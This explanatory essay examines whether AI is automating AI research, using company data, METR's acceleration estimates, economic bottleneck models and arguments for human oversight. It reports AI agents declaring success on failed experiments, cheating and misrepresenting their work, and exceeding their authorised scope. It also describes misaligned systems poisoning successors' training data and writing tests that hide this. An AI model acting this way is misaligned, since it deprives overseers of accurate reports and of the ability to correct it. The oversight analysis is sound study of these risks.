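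Both companies also compare the hours that agents and people work. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, a ratio that had been below one until June. At Anthropic, agents' hours passed people's in March, and by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. An hour of an agent's time may achieve a great deal or nothing. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, points out that these are hours of computing and tool use, not of useful work.

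Agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so an agent that never had to wait could in principle do five times as much work. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22%. In some teams, reading everything that Claude produced could take more than half the working week.

These figures fit a company in which people have given up much of the labour and become a bottleneck in directing it. They don't show that the direction is valuable, because an agent may be waiting either for an insightful decision or for a routine approval from someone who is away.

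### Carrying out research that people have chosen

Company statistics mix easy tasks with hard ones, so controlled tests are a better guide to what AI systems can do. These systems do best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score each attempt.

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, so real training should not be expected to become 52 times faster. The comparison with the researcher is still fair because both started from the same code,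 and Claude Mythos Preview was far better at this kind of work.

Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety and let them design their own experiments. The problem is whether a weak model can train a stronger one well. It matters because people may one day have to supervise systems cleverer than they are. Each training method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's help closes half the gap.

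Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, which would mean a score of about 65% in this example. The agents closed 97%, which would mean a score of about 79%. They worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people would work in a normal week, but the computing cost only $18,000, or about $22 an hour.

Besides writing code, the agents here proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared the findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' methods didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A group that can test hundreds of ideas against one score is likely to find some that do better on that score than on the real problem.

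AI systems do worse when success means convincing another researcher. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results. These authors may have favored their own approach, but they had spent months on the same question, so few people were better placed to notice that an experiment didn't support its conclusion.

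In January 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra reported four attempts to get a chain of six AI agents to produce a machine-learning paper, from the idea to the finished text. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. When the work got difficult, the agents tended to drift towards a simpler method than planned, and they declared success when the experiment had plainly failed. Trehan and Chopra also thought the agents had weak scientific taste. The agents ran on models from 2025, so today's models would probably fail less often at the programming.

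Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference does, so this shows that a machine can produce passable research, but not necessarily important research.

Some of the agents' faults would matter even if their technical skills were excellent. According to Chan and colleagues, today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. A person who can't trust an agent's report has to repeat part of the work to check it. High benchmark scores may also exaggerate how useful a system is, because a program can pass every automated test and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers.

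Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks in ordinary work at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one such task, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the cause, and confirmed a fix within about two hours. A person would normally have taken two or three days. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions were successes, so the 76% is less certain than the improvement over time. The tasks had no clear specification, but a person had still decided that each was worth doing.

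### Choosing what to do next

Very few tests measure research taste directly, and the most detailed one comes from Anthropic. The company reviewed real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

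Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher was wrong, so the judge should have preferred even a mediocre adviser's suggestions quite often. The result therefore doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. When Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

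If one decision in ten were the kind that goes wrong, Mythos Preview would have the better suggestion in about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). A laboratory that always followed the model would probably do worse than one that never did, just as a strong chess player can make a stronger program play worse. The model's advice would be useful only to someone who could tell when the session was going wrong. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months therefore matters more than either figure.

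AI has already beaten experts at a narrower task, predicting which of two research ideas will do better on a benchmark. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of ideas from published AI research. For ideas in language processing, a language model they had trained for the task was right 64% of the time, and human experts were right 49% of the time. Off-the-shelf models, like the experts, did no better than chance.

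That result depends as much on the experts' ability as on the machine's. If experts can't predict which of two ideas will work, a machine doesn't need much research taste to match them. But most of the ideas that a director rejects never reach a published comparison, and choosing between two methods for the same task is a small part of direction, since it doesn't help anyone decide whether the task is worth working on.

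OpenAI's records of how researchers use agents suggest the opposite. The company sorted the text that its coding agents produced into Epoch's phases and found that output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This is partly because the company measured the amount of text, and a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still make these decisions.

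Anthropic gives two reasons why the missing judgement may not hold AI back for long. Most progress between rare breakthroughs comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI systems already do well. Judgement may also be an ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

The first reason is better than the second. If most progress is incremental, a system could achieve much of it with mediocre taste and many experiments. But each experiment uses computing power, and a laboratory whose agents can test a thousand ideas a week still has to choose a few to include in a training run that takes months. Anthropic says that its staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. The second reason is weaker because jokes are plentiful and people can tell at once whether an explanation is right, while a model learning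 from big research decisions has only a few hundred examples, many of which took years to prove right or wrong.

### Whether AI is making AI progress faster

If AI systems are doing much of the work, AI should be improving faster than it used to. Until autumn 2026 there was little sign of this beyond what employees said about themselves. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because it had a small sample, coarse questions and a poor framing. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

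Even accurate staff reports of productivity gains wouldn't show the overall pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling that pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the fourfold gain its researchers had reported. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold gain would probably be enough.

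These estimates imply very different values of *λ* in the growth equation. If a researcher who works five times as fast counts as five researchers, a fivefold gain doubles the pace when *λ* is about 0.43. For a fortyfold gain to have the same effect, *λ* must be about 0.19, which would mean that extra research labour is worth very little. Redwood's figure is closer to what most models of research assume.

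The best evidence from outside the companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times.

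The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that estimate means AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's rate of progress, and without AI the company would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

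There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers:

- The result changes with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.
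- The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI systems improve fastest. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning.

Still, the estimates have been rising. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher partly because it includes unreleased Anthropic models. Someone looking only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

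AI is probably making Anthropic's progress noticeably faster, though perhaps by less than a factor of two. But in informal polls in October, employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. If they were even roughly right, something other than employees' time must be limiting the company's progress, which only doubled.

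Anthropic's computing power kept growing during this period, so a doubling of the pace doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% per index point, against a threshold of 15%, used earlier data and may now be too low. One year of faster progress could be the start of continuing acceleration or a one-off gain from giving every researcher a good assistant.

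METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in this conclusion.

Employees also told METR that AI advanced research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that such contributions would soon matter more. So the pace appears to have nearly doubled while people still chose the goals. This supports the first claim, that intelligence technology speeds up its own development, but it does not show that humans are no longer needed to direct that development.

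Better data could settle some of these questions. Chan and colleagues want companies to report what share of research contributions comes from AI, how fast algorithms are improving, and how spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI systems. Data on how researchers spend their time, and how often they overrule an AI system's plan and turn out to be right, would also help. A laboratory could test how well AI systems direct research by letting them choose the experiments in a random half of its small projects, then comparing the results with the other half after three months. None of the figures above comes from such an experiment.

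### When AI might do all of it

Forecasts of full automation differ partly because they are about different things. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, which the research intern doesn't do. If OpenAI met this target, people might no longer be needed to direct much of the research, but the company says they should still supervise the system. OpenAI has an interest in appearing close to its target, though it did announce its research intern on schedule.

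Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *When AI builds itself*, has estimated about a 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Building a successor without humans is much more demanding than OpenAI's target.

Chan and colleagues are more tentative. They cite extrapolations in which AI systems can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Calculations like this start from METR's estimates of the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours. Reaching three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, would take between five and six more doublings. Models would get there around the end of 2027 at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, or in spring 2029 at the earlier pace of one every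 seven months.

The calculation is less reliable than it looks, because Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours was already near the upper limit of what METR could measure. The tasks used to measure the trend also come with a goal and a way to tell whether the model has reached it, so a system might be able to finish a three-month project that somebody had specified but be unable to choose a good project itself.

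Extrapolating Anthropic's index gives an even earlier date. The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% in February to 26% in August. If it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would be above 90% in early 2027. thezvi also thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet a bottleneck. Even at 90% on this measure, people would still request and supervise the work, and the last few percent may include the decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

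At the other extreme, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 2050 for human-level AI in a spring 2026 survey, assuming it arrives this century. The forecast was for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, so panel members could expect AI to take over AI research decades earlier without contradicting that forecast. They would disagree with Clark only if they doubted that machines will soon be able to choose research directions and judge results, or that the machines' owners will let them.

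## Which inputs could keep human labour necessary

Even if machines learned to choose research directions, and their owners let them, AI research would still need chips, electricity and data, and perhaps some work that only people can do. A shortage of any of these could slow progress, but it wouldn't always make people necessary. For example, if a laboratory run entirely by AI systems had to wait a year for chips, hiring human researchers wouldn't make the chips arrive sooner.

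### Tasks that machines can't do

Tasks that nobody has automated slow progress and require people. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that such tasks could hold back growth no matter how productive machines became at everything else. Economists call this the weak-link argument. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation on a table of numbers. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

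Suppose a research project takes 100 days and its steps have to happen one after another. AI systems can do 90 days of the work, and a person has to do the other 10. Even if the AI systems took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so it could go at most 10 times as fast. In general, the largest possible speed-up is one divided by the share of the work that stays at human speed.

| Share at human speed | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
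|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If AI systems already work 100 times faster than people, making them infinitely fast raises the overall speed-up in the second row only from 9.2 to 10. Cutting the human share from 10% to 1% instead raises it to 50.

The limit is strict only for work that people can't divide among themselves. If the 10 human days consist of checking 100 separate results, ten reviewers can finish in one day. The laboratory would then go faster by employing more people.

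Human review can also determine whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself. In Burtsev's model, only part of the potential gain from better AI gets through testing, review and deployment to the next system. Suppose each unit of improvement could produce 1.5 further units. If reviewers keep up and 90% of that gets through, each unit yields 1.35 more and the loop grows. If they fall behind and only 60% gets through, each unit yields 0.9 and the loop fades.

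Charles Jones concludes that the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before economic growth accelerates, and the historical record suggests that this takes a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that in the American economy, machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The benefits of automation therefore arrive gradually, as fast-improving machines take over more tasks from slowly improving humans. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes about half of past growth to automation. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their paper projects output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

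These figures cover the whole economy, including nursing and plumbing. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. All three could be much more favourable in AI research, which happens mostly on computers, so the field could progress quickly even if the economy grew slowly.

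The human share need not stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the example above, if the human share fell from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 20 times and then to 40 times.

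*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model in which the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. How fast that share must shrink for growth to speed up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do their own share almost instantly, and the human-only share halves each time the technology level doubles. The most research the laboratory can do then doubles too. With the earlier values of *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, the extra research multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 1.41, so growth speeds up by about 7% with each doubling of the technology level. If the human-only share fell by only 30% each time, growth would slow by about 12%.

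People remain necessary throughout this example, even as progress accelerates. Davidson and colleagues' reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that weak links must prevent an explosion, but it doesn't show that people become dispensable. The reply also depends on automation continuing to spread, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will slow research. A laboratory could collect such data by recording what share of each project's days was spent on steps that only a person could do, and repeating the measurement with each new model. It would have to exclude steps that a machine could do but that company rules require a person to approve. If the share kept halving, the weak-link argument would become much weaker for AI research. If it stayed at 5% through several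 generations of models, research that people couldn't divide among themselves would never go more than 20 times as fast.

### Computing power for experiments

More thinking might make up for a shortage of computing power, or it might be useless without more experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can replace some of the other, as gas can replace electricity for heating a house. Complements are inputs that people need together, like bicycle frames and wheels. Researchers with more time to think might design better experiments and need fewer of them. But if every promising idea needs a large test, more researchers would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

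In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out whether computing power and researchers are substitutes or complements by looking at what AI companies bought as prices changed. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use *σ*% more computing power per researcher. The two are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions.

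Whitfill and Wu analysed 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One analysis counts raw computing power, and the other counts how many experiments that computing power could run at close to the size of the company's leading models.

| | Raw computing power | Large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated *σ* | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Relation to research labour | Substitutes | Complements |
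| What an explosion from software alone requires | *r* above 1 | Ideas that get easier to find |

A negative *σ* is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If *σ* is close to 0, a million AI researchers with no extra computing power would hardly improve algorithms any faster than today's staff. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because it would allow a fixed number of human researchers to produce an explosion without AI.

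The results are opposite because computing power became much cheaper while leading models became much larger. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power as its price fell relative to wages, which suggests that it was replacing labour. But the models grew so quickly that a large experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By this measure, companies spent more on experiments even as the price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

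The data can't show which analysis is right, mainly because companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used one third as much as training. In the second analysis, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

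Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with about 90% of R&D computing power going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, and an error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect the results. But if the ratio is this uncertain for one company in one year, nobody can be confident that it stayed constant for a decade.

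The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, *σ* fell to 0.89, just on the complements side, though they say their checks gave qualitatively similar results.

AI systems might also learn more than people can from small experiments. Suppose people need to test a model one hundredth the size of a leading one to predict what will work, while an AI system needs one only a thousandth the size. The AI system could then run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that they may learn little about much larger models from such experiments.

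Evidence suggests that this problem has been serious in the past. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and found little sign that the gains depended on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without some of the main innovations. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even with generous estimates for innovations they hadn't tested.

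Two innovations explained most of the difference, because their benefits grow with computing power. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The second was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and could reconstruct a total gain of about 3,400-fold. The two innovations made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

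A shortage of chips could therefore hide good ideas as well as make them less useful. An automated laboratory might test an architecture as important as the transformer on a small model, measure only a small gain and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues' result also weakens Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because that estimate assumes a gain in efficiency is equivalent to the same gain in computing power at any scale.

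However, the extrapolation is long, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while leading models have many billions. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on training models to reason. Newer methods may depend on scale more or less than the transformer does.

Scarce computing power is a good reason to expect slower progress than the most explosive growth models predict, but it gives little reason to think people will remain necessary. It makes choosing the right experiments more valuable, so a laboratory would have a stronger reason to keep people if they still chose better than machines. Once machines chose as well as people, the shortage would no longer be a reason to employ anyone.

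Cunningham and colleagues suggest how companies could measure whether labour and computing power are substitutes. The best test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of both and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected 5% more from doubling either one and 60% more from doubling both, labour and computing power would be strong complements. Testing new algorithms at several scales, including the largest, would show whether small experiments reliably predict results at larger scales.

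### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Experts can write more examples, but they can't easily demonstrate work that is beyond their own ability.

In some fields, automatic checking has begun to replace human examples. Suppose a model writes 1,000 versions of a program and 30 of them pass a set of tests. Its developers can train it on those 30 so that more pass next time, and nobody has to write a correct program by hand. The same method works for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It also suits much of AI research, because an agent can change the code that trains a small model and quickly test whether the model learns faster.

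The method works less well when checking is slow or expensive, as it is for new drugs. It also works badly when the standard is how people react. For example, a program that scores explanations can only predict whether one will reassure a worried patient.

People may therefore still be needed as a source of data in medicine, law or teaching after they are no longer needed in AI research. Much of this data need not come from paid work, since customers produce it whenever they accept or correct an AI system's answer. Companies get more of it as more people use their systems.

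Automatic checking doesn't completely remove the need for people either, because someone has to write the tests. If the tests miss a fault, training can make that fault more common. AI systems can write tests too, but someone or something has to judge whether those tests measure the right thing.

It is uncertain how much a shortage of human data would slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most past improvements in algorithms helped models get more out of the same data, which suggests that data need not become a bottleneck. Choosing data well also helps. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the creators of one dataset claim that it makes training ten times as efficient, although most older web datasets differ by no more than a factor of three.

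There are hardly any public figures on what companies spend on data. If companies published what they pay for human examples, ratings and tests, outsiders could see whether progress still depends on these inputs. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with new human examples and one only with its own automatically checked attempts. If the second copy did as well as the first at AI research but worse at legal advice, the need for human data would be limiting the product but not the self-improvement loop.

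### Chips, power and construction

The need for human labour is clearest in the physical supply of computing power. Chip factories already move silicon between machines automatically, but technicians install and repair the equipment. Builders and electricians build the data centres, and other crews build the power stations and power lines that supply them.

This work takes years, so it limits how fast computing power can grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. They think power, capital or economic growth may limit further increases. Capital is partly a human input too, because AI companies fund much of their spending with outside investment, which depends on people continuing to believe in them.

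An intelligence explosion driven by software alone, however, wouldn't need new factories, and existing chips would last for some time. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, 77% would still work after five years. Even if software had only doubled in efficiency by then, the remaining chips would do about 1.5 times as much AI work as the full set did at the start. In Burtsev's model, too, physical infrastructure can limit how much capability a company deploys without changing whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself.

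Power and cooling systems need prompt repair. A failed pump can shut down part of a data centre the same day, and at present a person has to replace it. So a laboratory without human researchers could keep improving its software for years without new chips, but probably not for long without maintenance workers.

AI development could continue indefinitely without human labour only if robots replaced these workers and those in the chip and power industries. Robots would also have to build and repair robots, or people would still be needed for that work. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic models of full automation, found that machines able to replicate themselves would dramatically raise economic growth even if people still did the research. Automating research alone might not have that effect. This suggests that physical work may limit the economy more than research does, even if AI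 systems take over research first.

Progress could accelerate long before robots took over most physical work. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI systems do all software research, while other sectors are only 5% automated. The model still reaches a mathematical singularity within six years, partly because higher economic output pays for more research. This result is not a forecast, because the simulation assumes that software research has no bottlenecks left and that recent trends in AI progress will continue. It does show that, at least in theory, an explosion could happen while the economy still has a large human workforce.

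The best measure of this dependence would be the number of human working hours needed to produce each unit of new computing power, from the chip factory to the finished data centre. If the supply of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the hours per chip must fall by about 70% a year to keep the workforce the same size. A company could test the need for maintenance workers more simply by keeping everyone out of one data centre and recording how long it continued to work.

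## Whether humans would still be needed as overseers

Even if machines took over every job in AI development, including repairs in the data centres, people might still need to check the process and be able to stop it. Measurements of progress can't show whether this oversight is needed, because a laboratory that dismissed its overseers would probably improve its models faster, at least until something went wrong. Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile was an early version of this concern.

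### What people could lose

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that automating AI research could deprive people of both the opportunities and the expertise to find faults. An engineer who works on training code every day may come across an error she wasn't looking for. She loses that chance once AI systems write and review the code, and after a few years without practice she might not recognise the error even if shown it. A company could therefore keep the same number of overseers and still get less oversight each year.

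Flawed AI systems could also pass on their flaws to their successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could "poison" the development of the next. For example, it might plant an unwanted goal in the successor's training data and then write safety tests that don't reveal it. Ord adds that a single system might corrupt all later ones in this way. This could happen even if the system intends no harm, since a system with a blind spot could leave the same gap in the tests it writes. An AI system may be unable to verify its successor's goals, so an outside check matters most here, although people could miss the fault too.

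Ord also points out that faster self-improvement would make each new model a bigger step beyond the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. The incidents of summer 2026 did little economic damage, but some companies changed their practices because of them. If ability had jumped much further, there might have been no such warning.

The third danger that Chan and colleagues describe is concentrated power. States, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest, and the owner of an automated laboratory might be able to do so. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a rival that feared this might attack first. Automation could also remove another check, which is that anyone who seizes power today needs the co-operation of many officials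 and soldiers, some of whom may refuse.

Oversight by the owner doesn't reduce this danger, because a system that obeys its owner perfectly makes the owner more powerful. The overseers would have to include people who don't answer to the owner, such as regulators, courts and independent auditors. These outside overseers could also abuse their powers. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed rule that lets a government slow down every company except its favourite.

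People might also have a right to a say even if the machines made better decisions. Suppose an automated laboratory developed products that cured several diseases and put millions of people out of work. The benefits might outweigh the harm, but the people who lost their jobs would have had no part in the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. More capable machines wouldn't weaken this argument, just as few people would give up elections because a panel of experts could choose a better government.

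### Objections to human oversight

Some people expect AI to speed up safety research too, so that safety measures keep pace with the risks. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which used its own AI systems to find more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal networks, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). The total doesn't measure how serious the flaws were, but human staff would probably have needed much longer to find them.

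Chan and colleagues accept that attack and defence might keep pace in cybersecurity, where both happen on computers. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to make each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the growth of AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research, discussion inside companies or society's response.

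Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model and 6 months to make it safe, and half of the safety work is people deliberating. If AI makes everything except the deliberation ten times faster, developing a model takes 1.2 months, but making it safe still takes 3.3 months. Safety work is almost twice as fast as before, but the company could develop nearly three more models in the time it takes to make one safe.

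The company could avoid this by waiting for the safety work, roughly as Amodei proposes. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. AI's help with safety research would make that time more productive, which justifies giving safety work more computing power but not removing the overseers.

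A second objection is that human review becomes a formality once the reviewers can't follow the work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee and that nobody can yet rely on AI to oversee them. Reviewers who approve work they don't understand delay it and give everyone else false confidence.

Reviewers don't have to follow every step, however. A bank examiner checks a sample of loans and tests whether the bank's own controls work. People reviewing AI systems could similarly plant errors to see whether a laboratory's checks find them, or compare reports from systems that different companies built. These methods would probably fail if the systems became far more capable than the reviewers, so somebody would have to keep that gap from growing too large.

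OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. Engineers call such a demonstration a safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

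OpenAI suggests comparing models using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. The measure is hard to use alone because two models with the same perplexity could need very different safeguards. Further training on programming or research tasks can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

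The most common objection to slowing AI development is that it hands the lead to rivals. Amodei accepts part of this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing model theft. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and the worry about China is manageable.

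Competition is a good argument against one company pausing alone for long. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by about four months, so a company that paused for three months would lose most of that lead. The argument is much weaker against a delay that applies to every leading company. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common standards. Such standards need a way to detect violations, and Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools for verifying that companies and countries keep their agreements.

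### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after agents at the company exceeded their authorised scope. Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic and urged every leading company to act as if the worst incident had happened to it.

In his September essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. He said that AI's growing ability to build AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and he feared that more capable agents, if as misaligned as those in the worst incident, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments seek a global agreement. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by staff of AI companies.

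OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect the public from misuse of a new model but wouldn't slow self-improvement, because the company could still use it for research.

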